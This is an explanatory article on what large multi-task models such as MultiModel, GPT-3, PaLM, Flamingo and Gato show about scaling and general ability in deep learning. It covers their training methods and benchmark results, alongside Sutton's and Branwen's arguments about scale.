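# Multi-task large models as evidence about the trajectory of deep learning

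## What multi-task models are and what is claimed from them

A multi-task model is one neural network that does many different tasks with a single set of weights. Prominent examples include MultiModel (Google, 2017), which handled images, speech and text; GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) and PaLM (Google, 2022), which work on text; Flamingo (DeepMind, 2022), which answers questions about pictures; and Gato (DeepMind, 2022), which captions images, plays video games and moves a robot arm. Researchers have since cited these models in disputes about whether deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, keeps improving as networks, data and computing power grow. They have also cited them in disputes about whether deep learning produces general ability or only many separate skills.

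### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another, using simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes outputs from the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The weights, also called parameters, hold everything the network has learned. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, compares weights to knobs that set the strength of the connections between units, and puts their number in large language models at hundreds of billions. The layout of units and connections is called the architecture. Two networks can share an architecture but have entirely different weights, much as two copies of the same spreadsheet can hold different figures.

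Training sets a model's weights by gradient descent. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first splits text, images or actions into tokens, such as part of a word, a small square of a picture or a button press. The transformer then processes these tokens as a sequence. At each position it can use information from earlier positions, and how much it uses from each depends on the content there.

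In next-token training the model receives a sequence and gives a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, the paper on Gato, state the rule for a sequence of any length. For three tokens it reads:

log p(s₁, s₂, s₃) = log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + log p(s₃ | s₁, s₂)

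The loss is the negative of this sum, so a lower loss means better prediction. The formula applies to anything that software can split into tokens. For example, a translation is text that follows the original, and a move in a game is a token that follows a picture of the screen. One training procedure can therefore cover tasks that seem unrelated.

Two common ways to apply a trained model to a new task are fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on data for that task, which changes its weights. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples into the input, such as three English words each followed by its French equivalent, then adds a fourth English word, and the model continues the pattern. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen was struck that GPT-3 could do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams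 this way after training only to predict text. A model that needs three examples of a new task had plainly already learned more of what the task requires than a model that needs thousands.

### One design, one set of weights, or several models

People describe very different situations by saying that "one system" does many tasks. Games for the Atari 2600, a 1980s console, are a good example because they became a standard test for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

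In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind researchers trained networks to play seven games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They used the same architecture, learning algorithm and hyperparameters (the settings an experimenter fixes before training) for all seven, except that they changed the number of frames the program skipped in Space Invaders because the usual number made the blinking lasers invisible. But each game still needed its own training run and produced its own set of weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up using the same kind of network, reports about 1.5 million weights and roughly a week of training on one graphics processor for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained for one game could not play another well.

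The same was true of MuZero, a later and much stronger DeepMind system. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was a general framework for training specialised players. Sutton replied that its makers had never aimed to build a single agent that could play all those games.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, did set out to get one. They trained a single transformer with 200 million weights on recorded play from 41 Atari games, and it reached 126% of human level on their summary measure, which averages the middle half of the games and so leaves out the worst. Separate single-game networks still scored higher. (Lee and colleagues also write that the early Atari agents needed different hyperparameters for each game. The 2013 paper contradicts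 this, at least for its seven games.)

A system can also combine several separate models behind one interface. A backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the 1980s used seven networks, one for decisions about doubling the stakes and six for choosing moves at different stages of the game. A modern assistant might likewise send photographs to one model and chess positions to another. The user sees one system, and its abilities may look the same as a multi-task model's. But the separate models share no weights, so each new task may need a new model. Training on one task can improve performance on another (positive transfer) or worsen it (interference) only when the tasks share weights.

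### The scaling claim and the generality claim

The scaling claim is that performance keeps rising predictably with model size, data and compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Its usual form is a scaling law, a fitted formula for the loss. Branwen applies one from the GPT-3 research:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second, sustained for a day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. For a thousand times as much compute, it gives 1.24. Each doubling of compute therefore lowers the loss by only a little over 3%.

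The claim would be false if the loss of larger models landed clearly above the curve. It would also fail, in a way that matters more to most people, if loss stayed on the curve while scores on real tasks stalled or changed unpredictably. The formula covers only loss. Branwen asked which abilities a further drop in loss would bring, and said he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

The generality claim is that one model gains abilities that carry over to tasks outside its training. It would be false if models did well on every task they were trained on but no better than an untrained network on held-out tasks. Reed and colleagues hypothesised that one agent could be capable at many tasks and, separately, that it could adapt to further tasks with little extra data. Only success at the further tasks would support the generality claim.

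Either claim could hold without the other. A network might improve smoothly and indefinitely at the tasks in its training mixture without getting better at others. Or scaling might stop improving models next year, while the abilities they already have still transfer well to new tasks. The scaling hypothesis combines the two claims, holding that making known architectures larger and training them with more data and compute is enough to produce increasingly general ability.

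A long list of tasks does not by itself show that a model is general. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Generalist Model*, a survey of multi-task models for images, call the quantity and diversity of a model's tasks "a robust indicator of the model's generalization capacity". But a network that learned only to add numbers below 100 written in digits and to translate English number words into French could score 99% on both tasks in two very different ways. Half of its units might respond only to digits and plus signs and the other half only to words, in which case an engineer could separate the halves without losing either task. Or the network might turn both "7" and "seven" into one internal code for the quantity and use that code for both tasks.

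Telling the cases apart requires a test that neither task contains, such as asking for the sum of "three" and "four" with the answer in French. The network with a common code has some chance of producing "sept", while the divided network can only guess. The same would be true with six hundred tasks, since a large network has room for a great many unconnected skills. "Sept" also counts as evidence only if sums in words never appeared in training, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet. Sutton complained to Patel that people have given language models so much data that researchers must guess what it included.

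### Sutton's lesson and Branwen's hypothesis

Two essays supplied most of the argument for expecting scale to work. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and draws its lesson from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition against programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges. Sutton argues that in each field, built-in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, while search and learning kept improving as computation got cheaper.

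Sutton chose his examples with hindsight, and each concerns a single field. A chess program that wins by search is still a specialist. Reed and colleagues nevertheless cite the essay for the statement that generic models have tended to overtake specialised ones. Sutton compared general methods with hand-built ones, so his argument concerns using one design for many tasks, but Reed and colleagues apply it to a single set of weights that handles them all. Sutton is also unsure whether large language models are an example of his lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. More recently, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

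Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3 and made a much stronger claim. His strong scaling hypothesis is that, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He attributes a weak version to DeepMind, in which general intelligence requires finding the right algorithms one module at a time, though each module can be very large.

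His argument starts from what a program must learn to predict text well. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Knowing letter frequencies reduces this to about 5 bits, and knowing spelling and vocabulary reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the program's sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7. These figures are rough, but his point is that the late gains are small. Getting "he" and "she" right throughout saves less than 0.02 bits per character. The remaining gap between a good model and a human reader consists largely of things like remembering that a character has died, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. A model that closed the gap would have to get all of them right.

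Branwen also answers the worry about unconnected skills by explaining why a large model might learn something general. Memorised answers are easy to learn and do well early in training. There are only 10,000 possible addition problems with two numbers below 100, and a network can store the answers. For numbers of up to six digits there are about a trillion, several times the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, and the simplest way to predict all the answers is to learn to add. With enough varied tasks, he suggests, the simplest solution becomes a general procedure for learning new ones. Sutton holds nearly the opposite view. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, and that where several solutions would work, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that generalises well. If a model does generalise, he thinks it is because researchers adjusted it until it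 did.

Branwen's case is much stronger on what a perfect predictor would need than on whether training ever produces one. He acknowledges that there might not be enough text in the world, the architecture's performance might level off, or the model might go on absorbing surface facts forever. He concluded from GPT-3 that none of this had happened yet, and he returned to the subject in a follow-up in May 2022.

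Six years after his essay, prominent researchers still disagree about scaling. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models alone will not reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once among the strongest believers in scale, now says that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that progress must again come from research.

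### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on the two claims comes from eight kinds of work, and they answer different questions.

- A demonstration can settle whether one set of weights is able to do a given list of tasks at all.
- Controlled comparisons, in which researchers train similar networks with and without the other tasks, can show whether those tasks help or interfere.
- Fitted scaling laws are for asking how fast the loss falls with size and data, and at what point two modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images) stop competing for room in the same network.
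- A series of models that differ mainly in size can show which abilities improve with growth, and whether they do so smoothly.
- Benchmark suites measure how wide a range of tasks a model handles, for as long as the tests are hard enough and their answers stay out of the training data.
- Statistics across many models bear on whether scores on different tests rise and fall together, as they would if some common ability lay behind them.
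- Tests designed to find failures probe whether a skill survives when someone changes the wording, the numbers or the setting of a problem.
- The record of predictions is a check on the word "predictably": did anyone say in advance what larger models would be able to do, and were they right?

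## Demonstrations with text and images

Researchers had trained networks on several tasks at once long before 2017, but the tasks were nearly always of one kind, such as translation between several pairs of languages. It was unclear whether the same network could also learn to recognise speech and classify photographs. MultiModel, trained on eight tasks, provided early evidence that it could, and GPT-3, PaLM and Flamingo later raised the number of tasks into the hundreds. Today's leading multimodal models score much higher on both text and images, and routinely accept the two in the same prompt.

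### MultiModel: eight tasks in one network

In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) jointly trained MultiModel on eight datasets. It learned to transcribe speech, label ImageNet photographs, caption pictures and parse English sentences into grammatical trees. The other four tasks were translation between English and German and between English and French, in both directions. (The paper lists the last of these as German–French but also describes it as the reverse of English–French.) Kaiser and colleagues name the datasets but don't give the total amount of training data.

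Audio, image and text data have different shapes, so MultiModel uses networks called modality nets to convert each into a common format, a variable-length list of vectors. A large shared body processes the list, and another modality net converts the result into words or a category label. MultiModel has four modality nets, for text, images, audio and categories. Tasks of the same kind share a net, so all four translation tasks use one text net and one vocabulary of about 8,000 word pieces. Kaiser and colleagues kept the modality nets small so that most of the computation would happen in the shared body.

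Given an English sentence, the user might want a German translation, a French translation or a parse tree. The network therefore begins every output with a command token, such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree", and learns during training which task each token specifies. This works well for a fixed list of tasks, but the user cannot ask for anything outside that list.

MultiModel put the right label among its five best guesses for 86% of ImageNet photographs, against 95% for the best specialist. Its translations were scored on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation. It scored 21.2 from English to German, against 26.0 for the best specialist, and 30.5 from English to French, against 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues had spent little time on tuning and expected the gaps to shrink.

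Modest scores are enough to show that one network can learn such a mixture. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so five random guesses would include the right one about 0.5% of the time, far below MultiModel's 86%. But the scores don't show how much the tasks shared inside the network. Two layers of the shared body each contain 240 small networks, called experts, and send each input through only four of them. Speech and translation could have used different experts almost all the time, which would have made MultiModel closer to several separate models. Kaiser and colleagues conjectured that even unrelated tasks share some basic calculations, and tested this by comparing joint with separate training.

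### GPT-2: finding tasks in web text

MultiModel's designers had to choose every task, find a dataset for it and give it a label. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, doubted that this approach could scale far. The two most ambitious multi-task projects in language processing had trained models on 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. Ordinary networks need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and the OpenAI team suspected that a network might need as many tasks to generalise to new ones.

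Their alternative starts from what a specialist learns, which is the probability of an output given an input. A general system also needs to know the task, so it must learn p(output | input, task). MultiModel received the task as a command token, but ordinary language can do the same job. Suppose a piece of text consists of the instruction "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation. The next-token formula splits the probability of the whole text as follows:

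log p(instruction, English, French) = log p(instruction) + log p(English | instruction) + log p(French | instruction, English)

The last term is what a translation specialist learns to maximise. A model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible, without being told which part was the answer. Real training stops far short of this. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labelled answers.

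Web pages contain demonstrations of tasks, though rarely so neatly arranged. In one page from GPT-2's training data, a man says he hates the word "perfume" but finds the French word, "parfum", somewhat better. Another page quotes a French patent notice, followed by an English translation. A model predicts the next words on these pages better if it has learned some French, so training on next-token prediction rewards learning French.

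Radford and colleagues built their dataset from web pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit, using only posts with at least three points from other users. They trained GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, on the resulting 8 million or so documents, which held about 40 gigabytes of text. They removed pages that were not in English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what researchers usually gave a system that learned translation from untranslated text.

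The model had no command tokens, so the researchers had to find text that would usually come before the output they wanted. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, because people online write it ("too long; didn't read") before a short version. Without this hint, the average summary score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. For translation, they used worked examples, with an equals sign between each English sentence and its French equivalent.

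The results were mostly poor. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU translating French to English, while the best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5. From English to French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset, while systems that looked up documents answered 30 to 50%.

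GPT-2 did better on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. It scored 55 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, while people score 89. It matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. But Radford and colleagues found that it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document. They judged its performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able" in practice. GPT-2 still showed something that MultiModel could not, which is that a model could pick up several recognisable tasks without anyone training it to do them.

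### GPT-3 and three ways of prompting

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but made the model over a hundred times larger. The new model, GPT-3, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 22% from an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. Books and English Wikipedia supplied the rest. The team repeated the sources it considered best, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web archive. By word count, 93% of the text was in English.

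Brown and colleagues tested the model in three ways, none of which changes its weights:

- In zero-shot prompting, the input contains an instruction in plain language and the problem to solve, with no worked example.
- One-shot prompting adds a single worked example, which is often how one person explains a task to another.
- Few-shot prompting uses as many worked examples as will fit in the input, usually between 10 and 100. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

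The distinction was new enough to cause confusion. Radford and colleagues had called all their tests zero-shot because the weights stayed fixed, even though their translation prompts included examples.

For most tasks, the researchers drew the worked examples at random from the task's training set. For multiple-choice questions, a program put each option after the question, calculated the probability GPT-3 assigned to it, and chose the most probable option, usually after adjusting for length.

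One way examples can help is by showing a model what kind of answer is required. In the LAMBADA test, the model must supply the last word of a passage. A text predictor cannot know that the passage ends after one more word, so it also gives probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as sentences with a blank at the end. With one example in this format the score fell to 72.5%, but with fifteen it rose to 86.4%. Much of that gain probably came from clarifying the task, since so few examples can hardly teach a model much English.

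In another test, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space was inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It solved about 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that GPT-3 learns the task from the prompt, because such puzzles are unlikely to appear in web text, though they could not confirm this.

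They also left open whether, in few-shot prompting generally, the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. Either could explain a rise in the score after a few examples. The difference matters a good deal for the generality claim, because a model that only recognises tasks has a very large collection of skills and a convenient way to select among them, while one that learns new tasks can go beyond that collection.

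### Where GPT-3 matched the specialists

The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with the best results that Brown and colleagues listed for earlier systems. Nearly all of those systems were fine-tuned, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The exception is LAMBADA, where the earlier best came from Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion weights. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for CoQA, which uses F1, and SuperGLUE, which averages several measures.

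| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answers to trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| COPA | The more plausible cause or effect | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| CoQA | Answers about a passage, in conversation | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE average | Eight language tasks, including COPA and WiC | 71.8 | 89.0 |
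| Natural Questions | Answers to factual questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h | Answers in high-school English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| ANLI, round 1 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 36.8 | 73.8 |
| ANLI, round 3 | The same, with different questions | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| Addition, 2 digits | The exact sum | 100 | None listed |
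| Addition, 3 digits | The exact sum | 80.2 | None listed |
| Addition, 4 digits | The exact sum | 25–26 | None listed |
| Addition, 5 digits | The exact sum | 9–10 | None listed |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive of these. The earlier best system had been fine-tuned on such questions and could search an index of 21 million documents while it answered. GPT-3 had only 64 examples and the information already in its weights. Yet on Natural Questions, which also tests factual knowledge, it fell well short of the same system. Brown and colleagues suggest that those questions depend on very fine details from Wikipedia. GPT-3's score depends heavily on which facts are tested, so it would be misleading to say simply that it can answer factual questions.

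GPT-3's weak results also have a pattern, since WiC and ANLI both ask the model to compare two pieces of text. It did no better than chance (50%) on WiC and only slightly better than chance (about 33%) on the first round of ANLI. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings for WiC, and none of them worked. A better prompt might still bring out the skill, but several failures with different wordings make that less likely.

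Averages can hide this unevenness. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, but it scored 92.0 on COPA and 49.4 on WiC. BERT-Large, an earlier Google model, averaged 69.0 after being fine-tuned on about 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, while GPT-3 saw 32 examples per task. So a general text predictor could rival a moderately good specialized model after seeing far fewer examples, though it was still 17 points behind the best one.

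(A bug in the team's filter also left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and Brown and colleagues marked the scores that this might have inflated.)

### Arithmetic and other invented tests

Arithmetic offers some evidence of what kind of skill GPT-3 had learned. There are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and GPT-3 got about 80% of a random sample of 2,000 right. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for those 2,000 problems and found 17. GPT-3 also got 94% of 2,000 subtraction problems right, only 2 of which turned up in the training data. When GPT-3 was wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, a mistake people also make when working out a sum.

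This is good but incomplete evidence against simple memorisation. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem (for addition, with a plus sign or the word "plus"), and would have missed the same figures in the columns of a financial table. The fall in accuracy from 100% at two digits to about 10% at five is harder to explain if GPT-3 had learned a general method. Someone who has properly learned to carry can add numbers of any length, though they make more slips as the numbers get longer. Branwen had argued that learning addition itself would be the simplest solution for a large enough model, but these results suggest that GPT-3 had learned only part of it at best.

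One arithmetic test combined three single-digit numbers, as in 9 × (7 + 5). GPT-3 solved only 21% of these problems, but scored 100% on additions of numbers below 100. The size of the problem space does not explain the difference, because there are 9,000 problems of the first kind, with three possible operations in each of two places, and 10,000 of the second. Perhaps web text contains far more plain two-digit sums than sums with brackets, but we cannot tell from the scores alone.

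Other tests gave similarly mixed results. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65%, compared with an average of 57% among college applicants. After reading one definition of an invented word, it could use the word in a plausible sentence. But it could almost never recover a word from its letters in reverse order, scoring under 1% even with a hundred examples, partly because it receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

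Brown and colleagues also asked about 80 people in the United States to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar group was right 86% of the time with articles from a deliberately bad model. The test measured whether the articles looked human-written, not whether they were accurate, though the researchers note that false statements could reveal that a model wrote an article.

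Outside OpenAI, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-3 beat specialist models on some tasks but not on SuperGLUE or the reading test SQuAD2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which recounts a discussion among researchers, describes their surprise that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

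Their surprise was reasonable, given how little of the design had changed since GPT-2. But comparing the two models provides poor evidence about scale. OpenAI had increased both the number of weights and the amount of text, and had also changed the mixture of sources, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models on the same data partly for this reason.

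### PaLM: more tasks and a human comparison

PaLM used the same recipe on a larger scale. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) describes a transformer with 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3. It trained on 780 billion tokens, 2.6 times as many as GPT-3. The model is dense, meaning it uses every weight to process every token, unlike MultiModel with its layers of experts. PaLM is named after Pathways, the Google system that let engineers spread one training run over several large clusters of the company's own chips.

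Google tested PaLM on hundreds of language tasks. According to Narang and Chowdhery, it achieved the best few-shot results to date on most of them, in many cases by a wide margin. This standard differs from the one in GPT-3's table because it compares PaLM only with other models that also saw just a few examples. A model can set a few-shot record and still do worse than one fine-tuned for the task. But a second company got broad few-shot ability from a separately built model, which shows that GPT-3's breadth was not an accident of one laboratory's data or code.

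The result that attracted most attention was PaLM's performance on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to InfoQ's *Google Trains 540 Billion Parameter AI Language Model PaLM* (2022), PaLM surpassed average human performance. The best human raters still scored higher. The human average includes people who found a task baffling or did it carelessly, so surpassing it shows that PaLM could do a wide range of unfamiliar tasks about as well as an ordinary person new to them, but not that it could do any one of them as well as someone who was good at it.

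InfoQ also highlights PaLM's ability to make logical inferences and explain jokes. A good explanation of a new joke is striking output from a text predictor, and one example is enough to show that it can happen. But a reader who sees only the successes can't estimate the failure rate, so a score on a fixed set of questions is better evidence than a page of selected conversations.

### Flamingo: adding pictures to a language model

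GPT-3 and PaLM had gained breadth by dropping the non-text modalities, such as images, that made MultiModel unusual. *Flamingo* (2022) describes how DeepMind brought images back without training an entire new network from scratch. The researchers took a working language model, froze it (so that training could not change its weights) and connected it to an image-processing network.

The connection works in three steps. First, a vision encoder, already trained to match pictures with their captions and also frozen, turns an image into a large set of vectors. Next, a small trainable network condenses these to a fixed number, so that a large photograph or a video yields no more vectors than a small picture. Finally, new layers between the language model's existing layers let each position in the text use information from the image that came before it.

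Inserting untrained layers into the middle of a working model would normally ruin its output, so the researchers multiplied each new layer's output by a number that started at zero. At the start of training, the combined system produced exactly the same text as the original language model, and the images gained influence only as training moved those numbers away from zero. The training data included about 43 million web pages with pictures in their original places among the text, as well as captioned images and videos.

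Web pages on which photographs alternate with descriptions contain worked examples of describing pictures, much as GPT-2's dataset contained examples of translation. Few-shot prompting therefore works with pictures as well as text. The same weights can caption photographs, answer questions about videos and hold a conversation about an image, though the model sometimes made things up in conversation.

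DeepMind tested Flamingo on 16 benchmarks. Given 32 examples of each task, it beat the best fine-tuned specialist on 6 of the 16, although the specialists had typically trained on thousands of times as much data for the task. GPT-3 had a similar record with text, coming close enough to specialist models to be useful across the whole range of tasks and overtaking them in a minority of cases.

Flamingo is weaker evidence about how learning one task affects another. The language model's weights were frozen, so training on images could neither improve what they encoded about text nor interfere with it, as it might have if text and images had competed for the same weights. The model's knowledge of language very probably helped with images, since the new layers were added to a model that already produced fluent text.

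## A demonstration with games and robots: Gato

GPT-3, PaLM and Flamingo could produce only text. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single transformer with 1.18 billion weights that could also output button presses in a video game or movements of a robot arm. Reed and colleagues trained it on eight collections of text and images and on 596 control tasks, in which a model must act, see what happens and act again. For the control tasks, Gato learned to imitate recordings of other AI systems.

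Control is a different kind of test from captioning or translation because small errors can build up. A bad move in a game, unlike a bad caption, changes the situation the model faces next.

### Turning pictures and movements into tokens

Before training, software converts everything into tokens, using a different method for each kind of data:

- It splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own number.
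- It cuts images into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and reads them row by row. A small network turns each square into a vector, so the squares have no numbers in the vocabulary.
- Button presses are whole numbers already. They reuse the first 1,024 numbers of the text vocabulary, and the model has to work out from the context whether a number means a button or a piece of a word.
- Joint angles, torques (turning forces) and similar quantities can take any value. The software scales each one to between −1 and 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, and gives the bins the numbers 32,000 to 33,023.

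For example, a torque of 0.5 lies three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so the rounding loses very little precision.

The software then puts the tokens in chronological order. Each step of a game begins with the observation (whatever the player can perceive at that moment), followed by a separator and the action. A recorded game becomes one long sequence of these steps, and the transformer receives up to 1,024 tokens of it at once. Gato has one output for everything, a probability for each token in the vocabulary, whereas MultiModel needed separate output networks for words and for categories.

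Later robot models, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, kept this method. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) groups them with Gato because all three output movements as tokens.

### A loss that ignores observations

Gato's loss is the next-token loss with one addition, a mask m that switches some tokens off:

loss = − Σ m(b, l) × log p(token l of sequence b | the tokens before it)

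The sum runs over every sequence b in a batch and every position l. The mask is 1 if the token is text or a recorded action, and 0 if it belongs to an image or another observation. For two steps of a game, with observations o₁ and o₂ and actions a₁ and a₂, this leaves only two terms:

loss = − log p(a₁ | o₁) − log p(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂)

Gato therefore learns to predict what the recorded player did in each situation, but the loss does not train it to predict what the game will do next. The same formula applies to captioning, where only the words of the caption count toward the loss, not the squares of the image.

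It was unclear in 2022 whether Gato should also have been trained to predict observations. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) describe JAT, an openly available model inspired by Gato and less than a sixth of its size. They trained JAT to predict the next observation as well as the next action, and found that this helped it learn to act. This isn't surprising, since a player who can tell what is about to happen probably understands the game better.

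### From a demonstration to an action

Many of the control tasks look alike at the start. For example, a picture of a simulated robot arm at a table doesn't show whether the arm should open the drawer or close it. MultiModel solved this problem for its eight tasks with command tokens, while Gato uses a demonstration. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that a quarter of the training sequences for simulated tasks began with an extra segment from a recording of the same task. Half of these segments came from a random point in the recording and half from its end, which shows the model what the finished task looks like.

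A trained Gato then acts in a loop:

1. The software converts a successful demonstration into tokens and places them at the start of the sequence.
2. The game or robot supplies an observation, and the software adds its tokens to the sequence.
3. Gato gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the action is complete. An Atari action takes one token, while the robot arm needs five (four for velocities and one for the gripper).
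4. The software turns the tokens back into a button press or a set of velocities and carries out the action. The result is a new observation, and the loop returns to the second step.

A simulation can pause while the model calculates, but a real robot arm keeps moving, and this one ran at 20 commands a second. Reed and colleagues therefore gave the model only the current observation on the real robot and had it produce all the tokens of an action at once. Computing an action still took about a hundredth of a second too long. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind*, a news article about Gato, the need for speed was also the main reason the model was small, since a larger one would have reacted too slowly.

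### Learning by imitation

The systems that produced the recordings had mostly learned by trial and error. Gato learned only to give high probability to the actions in the recordings, a method known as behaviour cloning, and did not practise the tasks itself. Reed and colleagues found that it worked well to keep only attempts that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score.

Gallouédec and colleagues trace the idea of merging several expert players into one network to 2016 work on "policy distillation", which reported both positive transfer and interference between tasks. Most such studies stayed within one family of tasks, such as Atari games. Gallouédec and colleagues found only one notable exception, Gato.

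Imitation makes it much easier to combine tasks. With trial and error, a single network would have to explore hundreds of games and simulations, many with rewards on different scales. When the model only has to copy recordings, moving a robot arm and writing a sentence become the same kind of prediction, so one training procedure can handle both.

The method has two main drawbacks. It requires a system that can already do the task, and an imitator has little chance of becoming much better than the system it copies. Still, when Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on 100 to 1,000 recordings of block stacking, it succeeded more often than the specialist that had made them. One likely reason is that the researchers gave the model each recording's score during this training, so that they could later ask for behaviour like the best attempts. But Gato could not have discovered a strategy that no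 recording contained, whereas programs that learn from self-play have discovered new strategies in Go.

Because Gato learned by imitation, good scores on its training tasks also don't show whether the skills it copied have anything in common. A computer that stored all the original specialists and loaded the right one for each task would match every specialist's score. Gato instead fits rough copies of them into one fairly small set of weights, which was new for such a wide range of tasks.

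### Results in twelve domains

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and reported expert-normalised scores:

score = 100 × (Gato − random play) / (specialist − random play)

A score of 0% means Gato did no better than random actions, and 100% means it matched the specialist. The table gives the averages for the twelve domains with published scores, all achieved with a single set of weights.

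| Domain | What the model has to do | Tasks | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follow written instructions in a grid world | 46 | 93.2 |
| DM Lab | Find its way through 3D worlds, seen from inside | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World | Handle objects with a simulated robot arm | 45 | 87.0 |
| DM Manipulation Playground | The same, with a different arm | 4 | 83.8 |
| Sokoban | Solve box-pushing puzzles | 1 | 68.0 |
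| DM Control Suite | Move simple simulated bodies, using readings of their state | 30 | 63.6 |
| Modular RL | Move bodies with different sets of limbs | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen | Play games with computer-generated levels | 16 | 60.8 |
| RGB Stacking simulator | Stack blocks | 1 | 58.0 |
| Atari Extended | Play further Atari games | 28 | 57.8 |
| Atari | Play classic Atari games | 51 | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite Pixels | Move simulated bodies, using camera images | 28 | 26.3 |

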